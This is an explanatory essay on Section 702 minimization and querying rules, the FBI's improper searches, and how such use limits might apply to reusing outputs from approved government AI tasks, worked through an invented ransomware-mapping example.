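# Minimization and querying rules as limits on the reuse of approved AI outputs

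## Approving a task and controlling what happens to its results

Minimization and querying rules limit what a government may do with information it has lawfully obtained. They come from American foreign intelligence surveillance, where a special court approves both the collection of communications and the rules on how long agencies may keep them, whom they may show them to, and when an analyst may search them for a particular American's name. A similar question comes up when an agency gets approval to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system do one job, and someone in another office then wants to use the resulting list or profiles for something else.

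Each case involves two permissions that are easy to confuse. The first covers an act, such as intercepting a foreigner's email or running a program on a body of data. The second covers what anyone does with the results, perhaps years later and for reasons nobody anticipated. Suppose an analyst reads an email lawfully taken from a foreign suspect, notices an American's name in it, and searches the rest of the database for that American. Because the search intercepts nothing new, its legality depends only on the second permission.

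A use rule is any binding limit on what people may do with data, or with something a system produced, after an authority has approved collecting or producing it. Repurposing means using a result for a purpose that was not part of the approval. The legal principle against it is purpose limitation, under which information gathered for one purpose is not freely available for another.

Section 702 of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides a long public record of use rules. The section was in force from 2008 to June 2026 and let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

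### Where Section 702 came from

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee found that the executive branch had long spied without warrants on people in the United States because of their politics. Under the original act, which is still in force, the government generally applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court, or FISC) for each target separately and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A judge therefore normally reviews each target before collection begins.

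The Bush administration bypassed that arrangement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a report for lawmakers. It began collecting communications in bulk outside FISA and went to the court only after the program became public in 2005. In January 2007 the court let the government decide which communications probably had a suspected terrorist at one end, but in May it again required separate approval for every target. The administration complained to Congress of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary fix that August and then, in July 2008, Section 702.

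Section 702 removed the requirement for a separate court order for each target. The court approved a program for up to a year at a time, and agency staff picked the targets. Because no judge reviewed individual cases, written procedures had to provide much of the protection that a warrant provides elsewhere. The law is worth comparing with AI because one approval covered a very large number of later acts that the approving judge never saw.

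### A year's approval, step by step

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, began the cycle by sending the court a sworn certification. It set out the categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies wanted to collect over the coming year, but did not have to name the specific facilities or places at which they would direct the collection. The two officials also had to swear that obtaining foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the collection, a wording that allows other purposes too.

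Congress also set outer limits on targeting in the U.S. Code section *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*. Agencies could not intentionally target anyone known to be in the United States, or a U.S. person (a citizen, permanent resident or U.S. organization) anywhere in the world. Nor could they target a foreigner abroad to reach a particular, known person inside the country. From 2024, a further rule with no exceptions barred them from collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one.

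The certification came with three sets of procedures. Targeting procedures governed whom the agencies could target. Staff had to have reason to believe that the person was outside the country, and had to avoid deliberately collecting messages between people who were all inside it.

Minimization procedures limited what agencies acquired, kept and shared about US persons. The definition in the U.S. Code (2023) ties these limits to the government's need for foreign intelligence, so they were not absolute. In general, an agency could not circulate a report that identified a US person unless the identity was necessary to understand the intelligence or assess its importance. Congress also allowed agencies to keep and share evidence of a crime.

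Querying procedures, which Congress added in 2018, governed searches of raw data ("unminimized" in the statute), meaning collected information to which nobody has yet applied the minimization rules. A US person query is a search that uses a term likely to identify a specific US person, such as a name or an email address. Agencies had to keep a record of every such term. By 2024, Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) staff also had to write down the facts that justified the search and, except in emergencies, get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer beforehand. A batch query, which runs many search terms in one action, needed a lawyer's approval.

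Of these, the targeting procedures dealt only with permission to collect, the querying procedures only with later use, and the minimization procedures with both.

The surveillance court then had 30 days to check that the certification was complete and that all three sets of procedures complied with the statute and the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. According to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the intelligence agencies' own guide to the program, the judges also considered how well the agencies had followed the rules before. The court gave its reasons in a written opinion.

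If the court found a defect, the government could choose to fix it within 30 days or to stop the collection (or not start it). Congress also restricted the use of whatever the agencies had already gathered under the defective part. They could not put information about a US person from that material, or evidence derived from it, before any court, agency or legislative committee. Nor could they use that information in any other way without the person's consent, unless the Attorney General approved because it pointed to a threat of death or serious injury. Once the government had corrected the defect, the court could let agencies use the earlier material.

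After approval, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could direct American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. A company could challenge a directive before the surveillance court. One that simply refused risked a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

Collection started only then. All targeting went through the National Security Agency (NSA), where three trained analysts reviewed each proposed target before approval, and the Justice Department later reviewed a record of every decision. The FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center received only the small part of the material relevant to their own missions. Even so, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news roundup by the anoni.net community,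 gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823 targets.

Analysts then searched the material and wrote reports from it. When a report mentioned an American, the writer usually masked the name by replacing it with a phrase like "named U.S. person #1". After a set period, the agencies had to delete any material that remained unminimized, regardless of who had written it.

### Americans' messages in the collection

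When an agency collected a foreign target's email, it also got the messages the target had exchanged with Americans. Incidental collection is the gathering of a US person's communications because the other party was a lawful foreign target. Collecting the mail of several hundred thousand people, all of them customers of American companies, will predictably bring in a good deal of American mail, although the word "incidental" can mislead newcomers into thinking this is rare or accidental.

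Nobody has established how many Americans the program affects. The agencies concede in their guide that they have been unable to produce an accurate and repeatable estimate, and that they are still looking for a method that would not itself intrude on Americans' privacy. That is a serious gap after eighteen years, and it leaves arguments about the number resting largely on indirect figures, such as counts of searches and of reports with masked names.

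The longest-running dispute about Section 702 is over what happened next to those messages. The agencies say that a query collects nothing. In their guide, they compare it to looking for a particular email in an inbox, and point out that a US person query could only bring up communications that a foreign target had sent, received or otherwise held. Critics answer that no judge ever found any reason to suspect the American whose name was searched. Both sides' claims are accurate, but they disagree about whether the approval to watch the foreigner also covered a search for the American. Reformers in Congress want to require a warrant for that search, and much of their support comes from concern over the FBI's history of improper searches.

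Some of the rules set separate limits on the later use of collected messages. Even when the FBI or the Justice Department could lawfully hold and read an American's incidentally collected messages, they could not use them to prosecute that person unless the case concerned national security or one of a few other very serious crimes.

### The law after June 2026

Section 702 always had an end date, and Congress usually amended the law when renewing it. The last full renewal, in April 2024, ran to 20 April 2026, and short extensions kept the law in force into June while members argued over a warrant requirement. Michigan Public reported that a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement seemed to be coming together. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for using his office against the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National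 Intelligence. Democrats who normally backed the program refused to renew it under Pulte, and the automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026.

Surveillance continued after the repeal because Congress had provided years earlier that any order or directive then in force would last until it expired. The court had approved a new one-year certification in March. Its opinion is still unpublished (EPIC, a privacy group, sued for it on 24 November), so the exact date comes from secondary accounts. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the approval to 17 March 2026. Collection and searches of the data can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 under the same order and procedures.

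Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating, but precedent favors the government. After the temporary law that preceded Section 702 lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued under it. The surveillance court held that the directive still bound the company. Congress later strengthened the wording of the transition clause, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement and has no reason to favor the program.

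A bigger change comes after March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) concludes that without new legislation the government will generally have to return to individual orders under the 1978 act, with probable cause for each target. Many current targets would presumably fail that test, because Section 702 required only that a foreigner abroad be likely to have or receive useful intelligence. The anoni.net roundup mentions a new application to the court as another possibility for March. That is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's reading, since the section that would have authorized a new certification no longer exists.

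Supporters want to act before then, preferably before Democrats take over both chambers in January. In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the authority, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*. The push comes from both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to hurry because next year would produce "a very different 702", as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

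Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and the program's best-known critic in Congress, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that reform now had a large following in both parties. On 12 November, a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Six days later, House and Senate negotiators had still not decided whether to include it, and the anoni.net roundup published on 4 December had no later news of a decision.

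### An approved AI task and what it leaves behind

An approved AI task is one that an authority, such as a court, an agency head or an oversight board, has allowed a government body to give to an AI system for a stated aim. Like a Section 702 certification, the approval describes the work in general terms, and most of the detail is decided later without the approver's involvement.

An output is anything the system produces in the task, such as a list of accounts, a score for each account, a summary of somebody's messages, a profile of the person who probably wrote them, or a program written along the way that can find more accounts of the same kind. A derived output is anything that people or machines make from an earlier output or from the protected data. If an analyst merges the list of accounts with a tax database, the merged file is a derived output. So is a model that an engineer trains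 on the profiles.

The analogy between surveillance data and approved AI outputs fits some outputs better than others. Section 702 governed messages that people had sent, which stay the same until someone deletes them. A score or profile contains new judgments made by the system, some of them wrong, and it can remain after every message it was based on has been deleted. The record of Section 702 is good evidence of how officials behave when they hold a large store of other people's communications and have rules about searching it, but each application of that record to AI outputs needs further argument.

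### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a foreign criminal group spreads ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An agency gets approval to have an AI system map the group's contacts, using communications the agency already holds lawfully. This mapping is the only purpose stated in the approval.

The system returns 4,000 accounts, ranked by how closely each seems tied to the group, with a short profile of each. About 300 probably belong to Americans, but the system inferred this from things like language and time of day, and some of the 300 will turn out to live elsewhere. The 300 likely include victims who wrote to the group to bargain over a ransom. A few may be accomplices, and others may be researchers or journalists who contacted the group.

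The agency files the map, and over the following months three requests arrive.

Request (a) comes from the agency's own cybersecurity staff, who want to warn the victims. To do that, they must work out which of the 300 are victims, identify them, and give at least some names to people outside the original team. Under Section 702, finding and warning American victims was one of the main reasons agencies gave for running US person queries.

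Request (b) is to give the police evidence of an unrelated fraud. One profile describes an American who seems to be sending false invoices to small businesses and has no visible part in the ransomware. An analyst noticed this while reading the file for another reason. The police heard about it and now want to know whether the other 299 profiles contain anything similar.

In request (c), a senior official asks which of the 300 donated to a particular political campaign. The map has no donation data, but a clerk could match the 300 accounts against donation records in an afternoon, and the AI system could do it in seconds. The result would be a derived output, a new and much shorter list of Americans selected by their politics.

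## Minimization: limits on keeping, sharing and naming

Suppose ransomware locks the files of a clinic in Ohio, and the clinic's manager emails the address in the ransom note. The address belongs to a foreigner abroad whom the NSA has lawfully targeted because of ties to a hostile government, so the agency collects her email. In it she negotiates the ransom and mentions that she can pay in cash because the clinic doesn't record some of its income. The NSA now holds an American's private message, although no judge has considered her case.

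The email is invented, but the rules for handling it are public, apart from some blacked-out passages. They appear in the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) and the FBI's *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved slightly revised versions in 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) discusses the changes, none of which alters the retention periods given below. Agencies will keep using procedures of this kind until March 2027.

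### The statutory definition

Congress defined minimization procedures in three parts. The first requires specific procedures "reasonably designed in light of the purpose and technique of the particular surveillance". They must minimize the private information about US persons that an agency acquires and keeps, and prohibit sharing it, as far as the government's need to obtain, produce and share foreign intelligence allows. The second is the rule against identifying US persons in reports unless readers need the identity or the person consents. It applies to information that is not foreign intelligence in itself. The third overrides the other two and lets agencies keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement.

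The words "particular surveillance" mean that a court cannot approve a set of rules once and for all, because rules that are strict enough for one collection program may be too loose for another.

"Foreign intelligence" is also defined more strictly when the information concerns a US person. According to the Congressional Research Service, information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the ability of the United States to protect itself against threats such as terrorism, sabotage and spying, while information about a US person must be "necessary to" that ability. The size of the ransom demand and the account that was to receive it might well pass the stricter test, but the clinic's bookkeeping would not.

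### Who receives the raw message

The NSA must store raw data in authorized repositories that only trained staff can open. It may pass the raw email to the CIA, the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center only if that agency has named the foreign target as someone whose messages it wants. The receiving agency then applies its own court-approved procedures. The NSA may also show raw material to a foreign government that can help with a translation or a technical problem, on condition that the foreign staff use it for nothing else.

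The FBI works under a tighter limit because it is also a police force. It may not load raw data into its analytic systems unless the targeted foreigner is relevant to an open, full national security investigation, which agents must have formally opened on a stated factual basis. The clinic manager's email therefore reaches the FBI only if the bureau already has such a case and the foreigner at the other end is relevant to it. Congress allowed two exceptions. The FBI director can lift the limit in an emergency, but must notify congressional leaders and the intelligence committees within three business days. The bureau can also take in material when another agency asks for its technical, analytical or linguistic help.

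In 2025 the FBI had access to material from about 3.02% of the nearly 350,000 Section 702 targets, or roughly 10,600 targets, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff study from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog for privacy in national security programs. The share was 3.20% in 2022 and 3.86% in 2023, so the ban Congress enacted in 2024, which turned an existing FBI policy into law, changed little.

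The 3% figure can also mislead because it counts foreign targets, and nobody has published the share of Americans' messages that the FBI can reach. Foreigners who matter to an FBI investigation are probably more likely than most to be in touch with people in the United States, which would put the FBI's share of Americans' messages above 3%.

### How long the agencies keep it

An analyst who opens the email must work out whether it is foreign or purely domestic, whether the target is a party to it, and whether it appears to contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. If every party was in the United States, the NSA must destroy the email promptly. The agency's director can make exceptions in writing, one message at a time, for reasons such as significant foreign intelligence or an imminent threat to life, but only if the NSA had properly targeted one of the parties.

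The clinic manager's email is a foreign communication because one party is abroad. The NSA must destroy an American's information in such a message at the earliest practicable point once someone can identify it as clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the collection, unless it is evidence of a crime. Someone has to read the message to make that judgment, so if nobody opens the email, the NSA can keep it until the time limit runs out.

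| Material | NSA | FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw messages that nobody has reviewed | Five years after the certification expires | Five years after the certification expires |
| Who may extend that period | The head of the operations directorate, in writing, for a specific category of messages | An executive at assistant director level or above, in writing, who must renew the extension every year |
| Foreign intelligence | No fixed limit where the rules would let the agency share it with the American's identity | No limit |
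| Evidence of a crime | No fixed limit once it goes to federal law enforcement | No limit, but for law enforcement purposes only |

The five-year period starts when the certification expires, which can be almost a year after the agency collected the message. An email collected in April 2024, under a certification due to expire in April 2025, can stay in raw form until April 2030. If the procedures the court approved in March 2026 keep the same period, unread messages collected under them can be kept until March 2032, nearly six years after Section 702 lapsed.

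Several exceptions suspend or restart the retention period. The NSA may keep a message that looks encrypted for as long as codebreakers can make use of it, and the five years then start on the day they decrypt it. The Justice Department can order the agency to preserve material for a lawsuit. Staff who are not working on the lawsuit then generally lose access to anything the NSA would otherwise have destroyed, which limits the use of that material to the lawsuit. Both agencies may also hold copies for up to a year to check whether someone has broken into their systems.

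Each of these exceptions is sensible on its own, but together they make "five years" a poor summary of how long the government can keep an American's email. That depends mainly on whether an analyst has judged the email to be foreign intelligence. Once an analyst has done so, the FBI's time limit no longer applies.

### When a name may appear

The NSA can report on the ransom demand if it masks the clinic manager's identity, so that nobody could reasonably connect the information with her. Deleting her name may not be enough, because "the manager of a clinic in a small Ohio town, attacked on 3 May" identifies her to anyone who reads the local paper. The NSA therefore also counts unique titles, addresses and other personal identifiers as identifying information.

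The agency may include her identity, or reveal it later to a reader who asks (officials call this unmasking), only if the recipient needs it to perform official duties and the case fits one of the grounds on a list. Some grounds concern suspicion, for instance that the American may be an agent of a foreign power or involved in international terrorism. Others cover people who have done nothing wrong, as when the identity is necessary to understand the intelligence or to assess a weakness in a computer network. The network ground could well justify giving the clinic's name to an official whose job is to deal with the attack.

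Masking protects people mostly at the point where information leaves the system. The FBI must strike out or replace an American's information before using it for further investigation, analysis or sharing, unless it appears to be foreign intelligence, necessary to understand such intelligence, or evidence of a crime. This requirement does not apply to processing or analyzing the message inside the bureau's storage systems, so an agent working there may see the manager's name throughout.

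The FBI's procedures also tell staff to take particular care with information about Americans' politics, religion, journalism, medical treatment and sex lives. The extra protection is limited. Staff must determine that such information meets the usual standard before putting it in a report, but if it does, they may keep and share it like any other information.

### The exception for evidence of a crime

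The manager's remark about cash has nothing to do with foreign intelligence, but it may be the easiest part of the email to share with her name attached, because it looks like evidence of tax evasion.

Under the third part of the statutory definition, the crime can be minor and need not be related to the reason for the surveillance. The definition does not stop the NSA from passing such evidence to law enforcement, though the agency must follow older government rules on crime reporting when it does. The restriction on prosecutions would probably keep the email itself out of a tax trial, but it would not prevent the NSA from handing the email over.

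There is a reasonable case for the exception, since few people would want an analyst who reads about a planned murder to be legally obliged to forget it. But the wording also covers minor crimes like the one involving the clinic's cash drawer, and a larger store of messages will contain more of them. Since 2024 a separate rule has barred the FBI from most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, but it does not affect what an analyst comes across while reading for another reason.

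### The drug-trafficking certification of 2025

The surveillance court had to address this problem directly when the government asked to use Section 702 against the drug trade. In April 2024, Congress had added international trafficking in opioids, cocaine and similar drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence. That December, the government submitted a new certification, Certification D, with its own procedures.

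The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later explained that two features made it different from the existing certifications. The targets needed no connection to a foreign government or terrorist group, and they could include fairly minor figures in the drug trade. Such people talk about many other things, so the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that much of the material would not be foreign intelligence, and some of it would concern Americans. The court also expected more evidence of ordinary drug crime than the other certifications produced.

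On 20 February 2025 the court approved the certification, the targeting procedures and the FBI's procedures, but rejected the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures. It distinguished between collecting information and using it later. The court judged the collection by the looser "relates to" standard because only foreigners abroad could be targets, and the collection passed. It held that the stricter "necessary to" standard applies when an analyst searches for an American or shares an American's information. The NSA's and CIA's procedures did not explicitly mention that stricter standard.

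Suppose a courier abroad gets a message from a cousin in Texas who wants to buy a few pills. The message relates to international trafficking and might help convict the cousin, but it is hard to argue that the United States needs the cousin's name to protect itself against the international drug trade.

The government replied that its procedures already contained the stricter standard, because they adopted the statutory definition of foreign intelligence, and that its staff knew the definition well. The argument had some force, since the same court had approved procedures with the same omission five months earlier. But the judge found that the omission now mattered because the new collection was so broad that analysts would see far more information about Americans that did not meet the standard. Without express wording and practical guidance, the procedures violated both the minimization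 statute and the Fourth Amendment.

The agencies submitted new versions in March. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, these state the necessity standard expressly, explain to staff how to apply it, and require them to document their decisions that keeping or sharing an American's information is necessary. The court approved the new versions on 9 April 2025 and ordered the government to report on the training of staff with access to the data, provide quarterly figures on searches for Americans and on the sharing of their information, and submit random samples of the searches. The samples had to include the written justifications and the results, so the judge could compare an analyst's stated reason for a search with what it returned.

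The FBI does not receive this collection for its own investigations or analysis. When it released the opinions, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) explained that the FBI may only provide technical help to the NSA and the CIA. The two agencies can still send the FBI minimized reports and evidence.

They must meet an extra requirement, which the government itself proposed, before sharing some of that evidence. If the only reason for sharing an American's information is a drug crime outside the international trade in the listed drugs, a high-level official must first find in writing that the evidence points to a significant quantity of drugs or to something that makes them more lethal, and that sharing it is necessary to protect against serious crime. The government told the court that this would help keep the certification from becoming "an instrument of ordinary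 crime control". The evidence-of-crime exception rarely sets a threshold for seriousness.

In March 2025 the court declined to require the same changes for the other three certifications, because their targets had to have some link to a foreign government, a terrorist group or another specified subject. A year later, the oversight board's staff thought it was too early to judge whether the new wording had changed what analysts do, because the agencies had begun using the certification only in mid-2025.

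### When the systems cannot delete

To follow deletion rules, an agency must be able to find what it has to delete. When the Justice Department suspects that the NSA should never have targeted an account, the NSA must, within ten business days, start identifying everything that came from the account, including reports that drew on it, and enter the material on a "Master Purge List" that restricts further use. It has 90 days to finish. If the final decision goes against the NSA, it has another 30 days to destroy the material, revise or recall the reports, and tell recipients of a recalled report not to use it for any purpose. The Justice Department informs the surveillance court when the NSA misses a deadline.

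A report can be traced if it cites its sources. A model trained on the same messages would be much harder to deal with, and the timetable was clearly written with reports in mind.

Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5, Britain's domestic security service, to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British intelligence services. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019 by holding intercepted material in systems that lacked proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting it. Senior MI5 officials had known of serious compliance risks long before they told the oversight body in 2019. During that time, Home Secretaries kept approving warrants that legally depended on those safeguards. The tribunal faulted the Home Office for not making adequate inquiries but did not quash the warrants.

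The ministers who signed those warrants could read the retention rules, but they couldn't tell from them whether MI5's computers were able to apply them. An authority that approves an AI task based on a promise of deletion likewise can't tell whether the deletion will work unless someone tests it first.

### The 300 names

If an agency applied these rules by analogy to an AI output such as the ransomware map in the earlier example, the first difficulty would be deciding who counts as an American. Under both the NSA's and the FBI's procedures, a person whose location is unknown counts as a foreigner unless the circumstances support a reasonable belief that they are a US person. The system's evidence about the 300 is language and time of day. If the agency decides that this supports a reasonable belief, all 300 get protection, including those who turn out to live in Toronto; otherwise, none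 do. Neither agency's procedures specify how probable it must be that someone is a US person for the belief to be reasonable. Any Americans the system missed among the other 3,700 accounts have no protection until somebody notices.

If the agency treats the 300 as Americans, a report on the group for general circulation should mask nearly all of them. The few accomplices might be named, either because the group's operations can't be understood without them or because their profiles contain evidence of a crime. The journalists and researchers should stay masked, and the agency must delete their messages once an analyst has concluded that the messages are irrelevant. The agency would also have to edit the profiles, since a good profile can identify someone without a name.

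Request (a), from the cybersecurity staff who want to warn victims, would probably succeed because they need the identities for their official duties and the network-security ground applies. They should get only the victims' names.

The police in request (b) could receive the profile of the person who seems to be sending false invoices if there is a reasonable belief that it contains evidence of a crime, even if the fraud has no connection to ransomware. An agency should be wary of treating the profile itself as that evidence, because it is a machine's inference, whereas an investigator could check the invoices or messages behind it. Going through the other 299 profiles for similar offenses falls under the rules for searching.

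Request (c), the official's wish for a list of political donors, fits none of the NSA's grounds for revealing an identity. US campaign donations above a small amount are public, and minimization does not protect public information, but the fact that a particular donor had contact with a ransomware group is private. Sending the matched list to another office would therefore break the rules. It is less clear whether compiling the list without sending it anywhere would break them too. The FBI lets staff analyze raw data only as far as needed to decide whether it is foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, which would rule out sorting by donation. But that limit applies to raw data. Once someone has judged the map to be foreign intelligence, the FBI may keep it for "further investigation and analysis", and an official trying to justify the list would start with that phrase.

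The deletion dates have a similar gap. Unreviewed messages would be deleted five years after their certification expired, but the map would be kept, with no time limit at the FBI, if an analyst had classed it as foreign intelligence. Once the victims' emails were deleted, nobody could check whether their profiles had been accurate.

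## The test for searching collected data, and how the FBI broke it

Minimization rules mostly concern what leaves an agency's storage. A different test, the query standard, applies when an analyst searches that storage for someone. Under such a rule, an agency would have to decide whether the police in request (b) could have the other 299 profiles checked for fraud.

The FBI's current version of the test has three parts, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence. The search term must be reasonably tailored to find it without unnecessarily pulling in other material. The searcher must also have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to retrieve foreign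 intelligence.

Suppose the FBI is investigating hackers who work for a hostile government, and it holds raw email from one of them. A hospital in Denver reports that a billing clerk got a message from an address the hackers use. An agent searches for the clerk's work email address to learn what the hackers were after. This search would pass because its purpose is foreign intelligence, the term fits a single account, and the hospital's report is a specific fact. Fairly small changes would make it improper.

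| Part of the standard | A search that fails it |
|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence purpose | The agent looks up a landlord in the middle of a rent dispute |
| Reasonable tailoring | The agent types only the clerk's last name, Garcia, with nothing to narrow the results |
| Specific facts | The agent searches for all 900 hospital employees in case the hackers wrote to any of them |

The facts have to link the person to the data, which is different from suspecting the person of something. A search for the clerk's address passes even though she is a victim. An agent might have good reason to think a man robbed a bank, but a search for his name would fail if the agent had no reason to expect it in the foreign hackers' mail.

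Until April 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime, which the other three agencies with access to raw data could not do. The searches it was faulted for between 2018 and 2023 therefore failed a looser test than today's.

By analogy, checking the 299 profiles for false invoices would fail the current version of the test because of its purpose alone. The older version allowed the FBI to search for that purpose, but the check would still fail because one suspicious profile is no reason to expect fraud in the rest. Request (c), for political donors, fails both versions.

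### The ruling of October 2018

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the FBI's searches and must report every violation they find to the surveillance court. For some years after 2008 they found few violations, but from about 2016 they found many more. In March 2017 the FBI ran over 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings. On one day that December it ran 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers, according to The Daily Beast.

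In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg held that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He found most of the wording acceptable, but the FBI had run so many unjustified searches for information about Americans that he saw a "serious risk of unwarranted intrusion into the private communications" of a large number of them.

He also found a defect in the text. Despite the new duty to record US person query terms, the FBI proposed to keep logging every query term without noting which ones identified Americans. It also did not require staff to write down why they expected a search for an American to find anything, although the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center all required this.

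Boasberg suggested a fix that required little work, which came from outside lawyers the court had appointed to advise it. Before opening the results of a search for an American, the employee would write down, often in a single sentence, why the search was likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government appealed rather than adopt this requirement.

### The appeal

In July 2019 the government lost *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* on narrow grounds. It had argued to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review that a log of every search term necessarily includes every term used to search for an American. The judges replied that nobody could extract a list of those terms from such a log, or even a representative sample, so overseers would have nothing to review. Staff had to mark the terms only as far as was reasonably feasible. They could rely on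 presumptions when they didn't know whether someone was American, and the judges did not expect them to investigate everyone's citizenship.

Since the FBI would have to rewrite its procedures anyway, the appeals court declined to decide whether they also violated the Fourth Amendment, so it neither upheld nor reversed Boasberg's constitutional ruling. A stay had kept his order from taking effect.

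The government submitted new procedures in August, and the surveillance court approved them on 4 September 2019. According to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019), the procedures required FBI staff to mark US person terms and to record a reason before reading the results of a search for an American. Boasberg had proposed this remedy almost eleven months before the court approved it.

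### The opinions of 2019 and 2020

The next annual review came only three months later, in December 2019. It found that in August the FBI had searched Section 702 data for information about roughly 16,000 people. The public version of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021), which recounts the episode, blacks out what the people had in common. The Justice Department's reviewers thought the searches for seven of them were proper. The FBI defended all 16,000, a position the court called "unsupportable".

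The court nevertheless approved the procedures again. The FBI had barely begun to require written reasons, so the improper searches showed little about whether the requirement would work.

By November 2020 the reviewers had visited more field offices and found more violations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) described a technical specialist who had used Section 702 data to run background checks on visitors and applicants. Some had asked to join the FBI's Citizens Academy, a program that teaches community leaders about law enforcement. Others needed to enter the office to make repairs, or had come in to offer a tip or report that they were victims of a crime. Newsmax reported 124 searches. It is hard to see why a repairman's name, for example, would be likely to appear in a foreign spy's email.

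At one office the reviewers found 40 searches made for investigations into health-care fraud, violent gangs, public corruption and other matters unrelated to national security. The searches returned numerous Section 702 items. The FBI was still allowed to search for evidence of a crime at the time. But in 2018 Congress had required it to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American in an ordinary criminal investigation, except where life or safety was at stake, and the bureau had never applied for one.

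The reviewers found similar violations at seven field offices in all. The FBI told the court that it had not used the material in any court proceeding or investigation, even where an employee had opened and read it. The court thought similar violations had probably happened across the bureau.

Most of these searches also dated from before the new written-reason rule. The pandemic then stopped on-site reviews, so the court had almost no evidence of what happened after the rule took effect. It approved the procedures "under these unique circumstances" and ordered quarterly reports on batch queries for Americans. The reports had to state how many of these queries the FBI ran, how many written reasons reviewers had checked, and how many queries lacked a reasonable basis. The court also expanded the reporting requirements for searches that sought only evidence of a crime.

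### The dispute inside the government

The court's September 2021 order, in some ways the most revealing document of the series, concerns cases in which Justice Department reviewers found a search improper and the FBI, apparently at management level, insisted it was proper.

For more than three years, one part of the FBI had routinely searched for everyone named in homicide reports, including victims, witnesses and relatives. The reviewers saw no reason to expect results. The FBI answered that a search for a murder victim was reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime because the person had been murdered. On that reading, the test would permit a search for anyone affected by a crime.

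In June 2020 the bureau ran a batch query on 133 people whom police had arrested during that summer's protests. The employee was looking for ties to terrorism but had no specific sign that FBI databases held any. The FBI argued that an arrested person has presumably committed an offense, so the search met the standard for evidence of a crime. It also cited information about a foreign effort to spread protest messages, which the employee had not relied on for the search. The court rejected the argument about arrests and the one about homicide victims.

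According to the order, the 133 searches ran on data from the parts of FISA that cover surveillance under individual orders, physical searches and business records, not on Section 702 data. Many retellings miss this. The inspector general's history lists a batch query on arrested protesters among the Section 702 violations, so either there was more than one such batch or the history doesn't distinguish the two kinds of data. Most of the homicide searches also ran on data from outside Section 702, though similar ones reached Section 702 material in November 2019. The government had told the court that the standard was practically the same for both kinds of data, so these cases are still good evidence of how the FBI read the test.

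The same order listed 656 searches on people in the United States who an analyst thought might interest a party whose identity is redacted from the public version. The court considered these a closer case but accepted the reviewers' view that they were improper. Other searches covered two political activist groups, at least 790 defense contractors with security clearances, and people the FBI might want to recruit as sources. The employees were mostly vetting people, often checking for "derogatory information" without reason to think there was any.

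By then the written-reason rule had also proved weaker than Boasberg intended. Staff could usually satisfy it by choosing a broad category from a menu, and the court doubted that this was a statement of facts. The court concluded that the FBI's reading of the standard was "unreasonably lenient" and that further safeguards would have limited effect while the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about what the standard meant. For example, requiring a lawyer to approve large batches of searches would not help much if the lawyer misunderstood the standard in the same way as the agents.

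According to a footnote, the Justice Department had informally told the court that future violation notices would leave out any dissent from the FBI. The court had learned of the disagreement from such passages in earlier notices.

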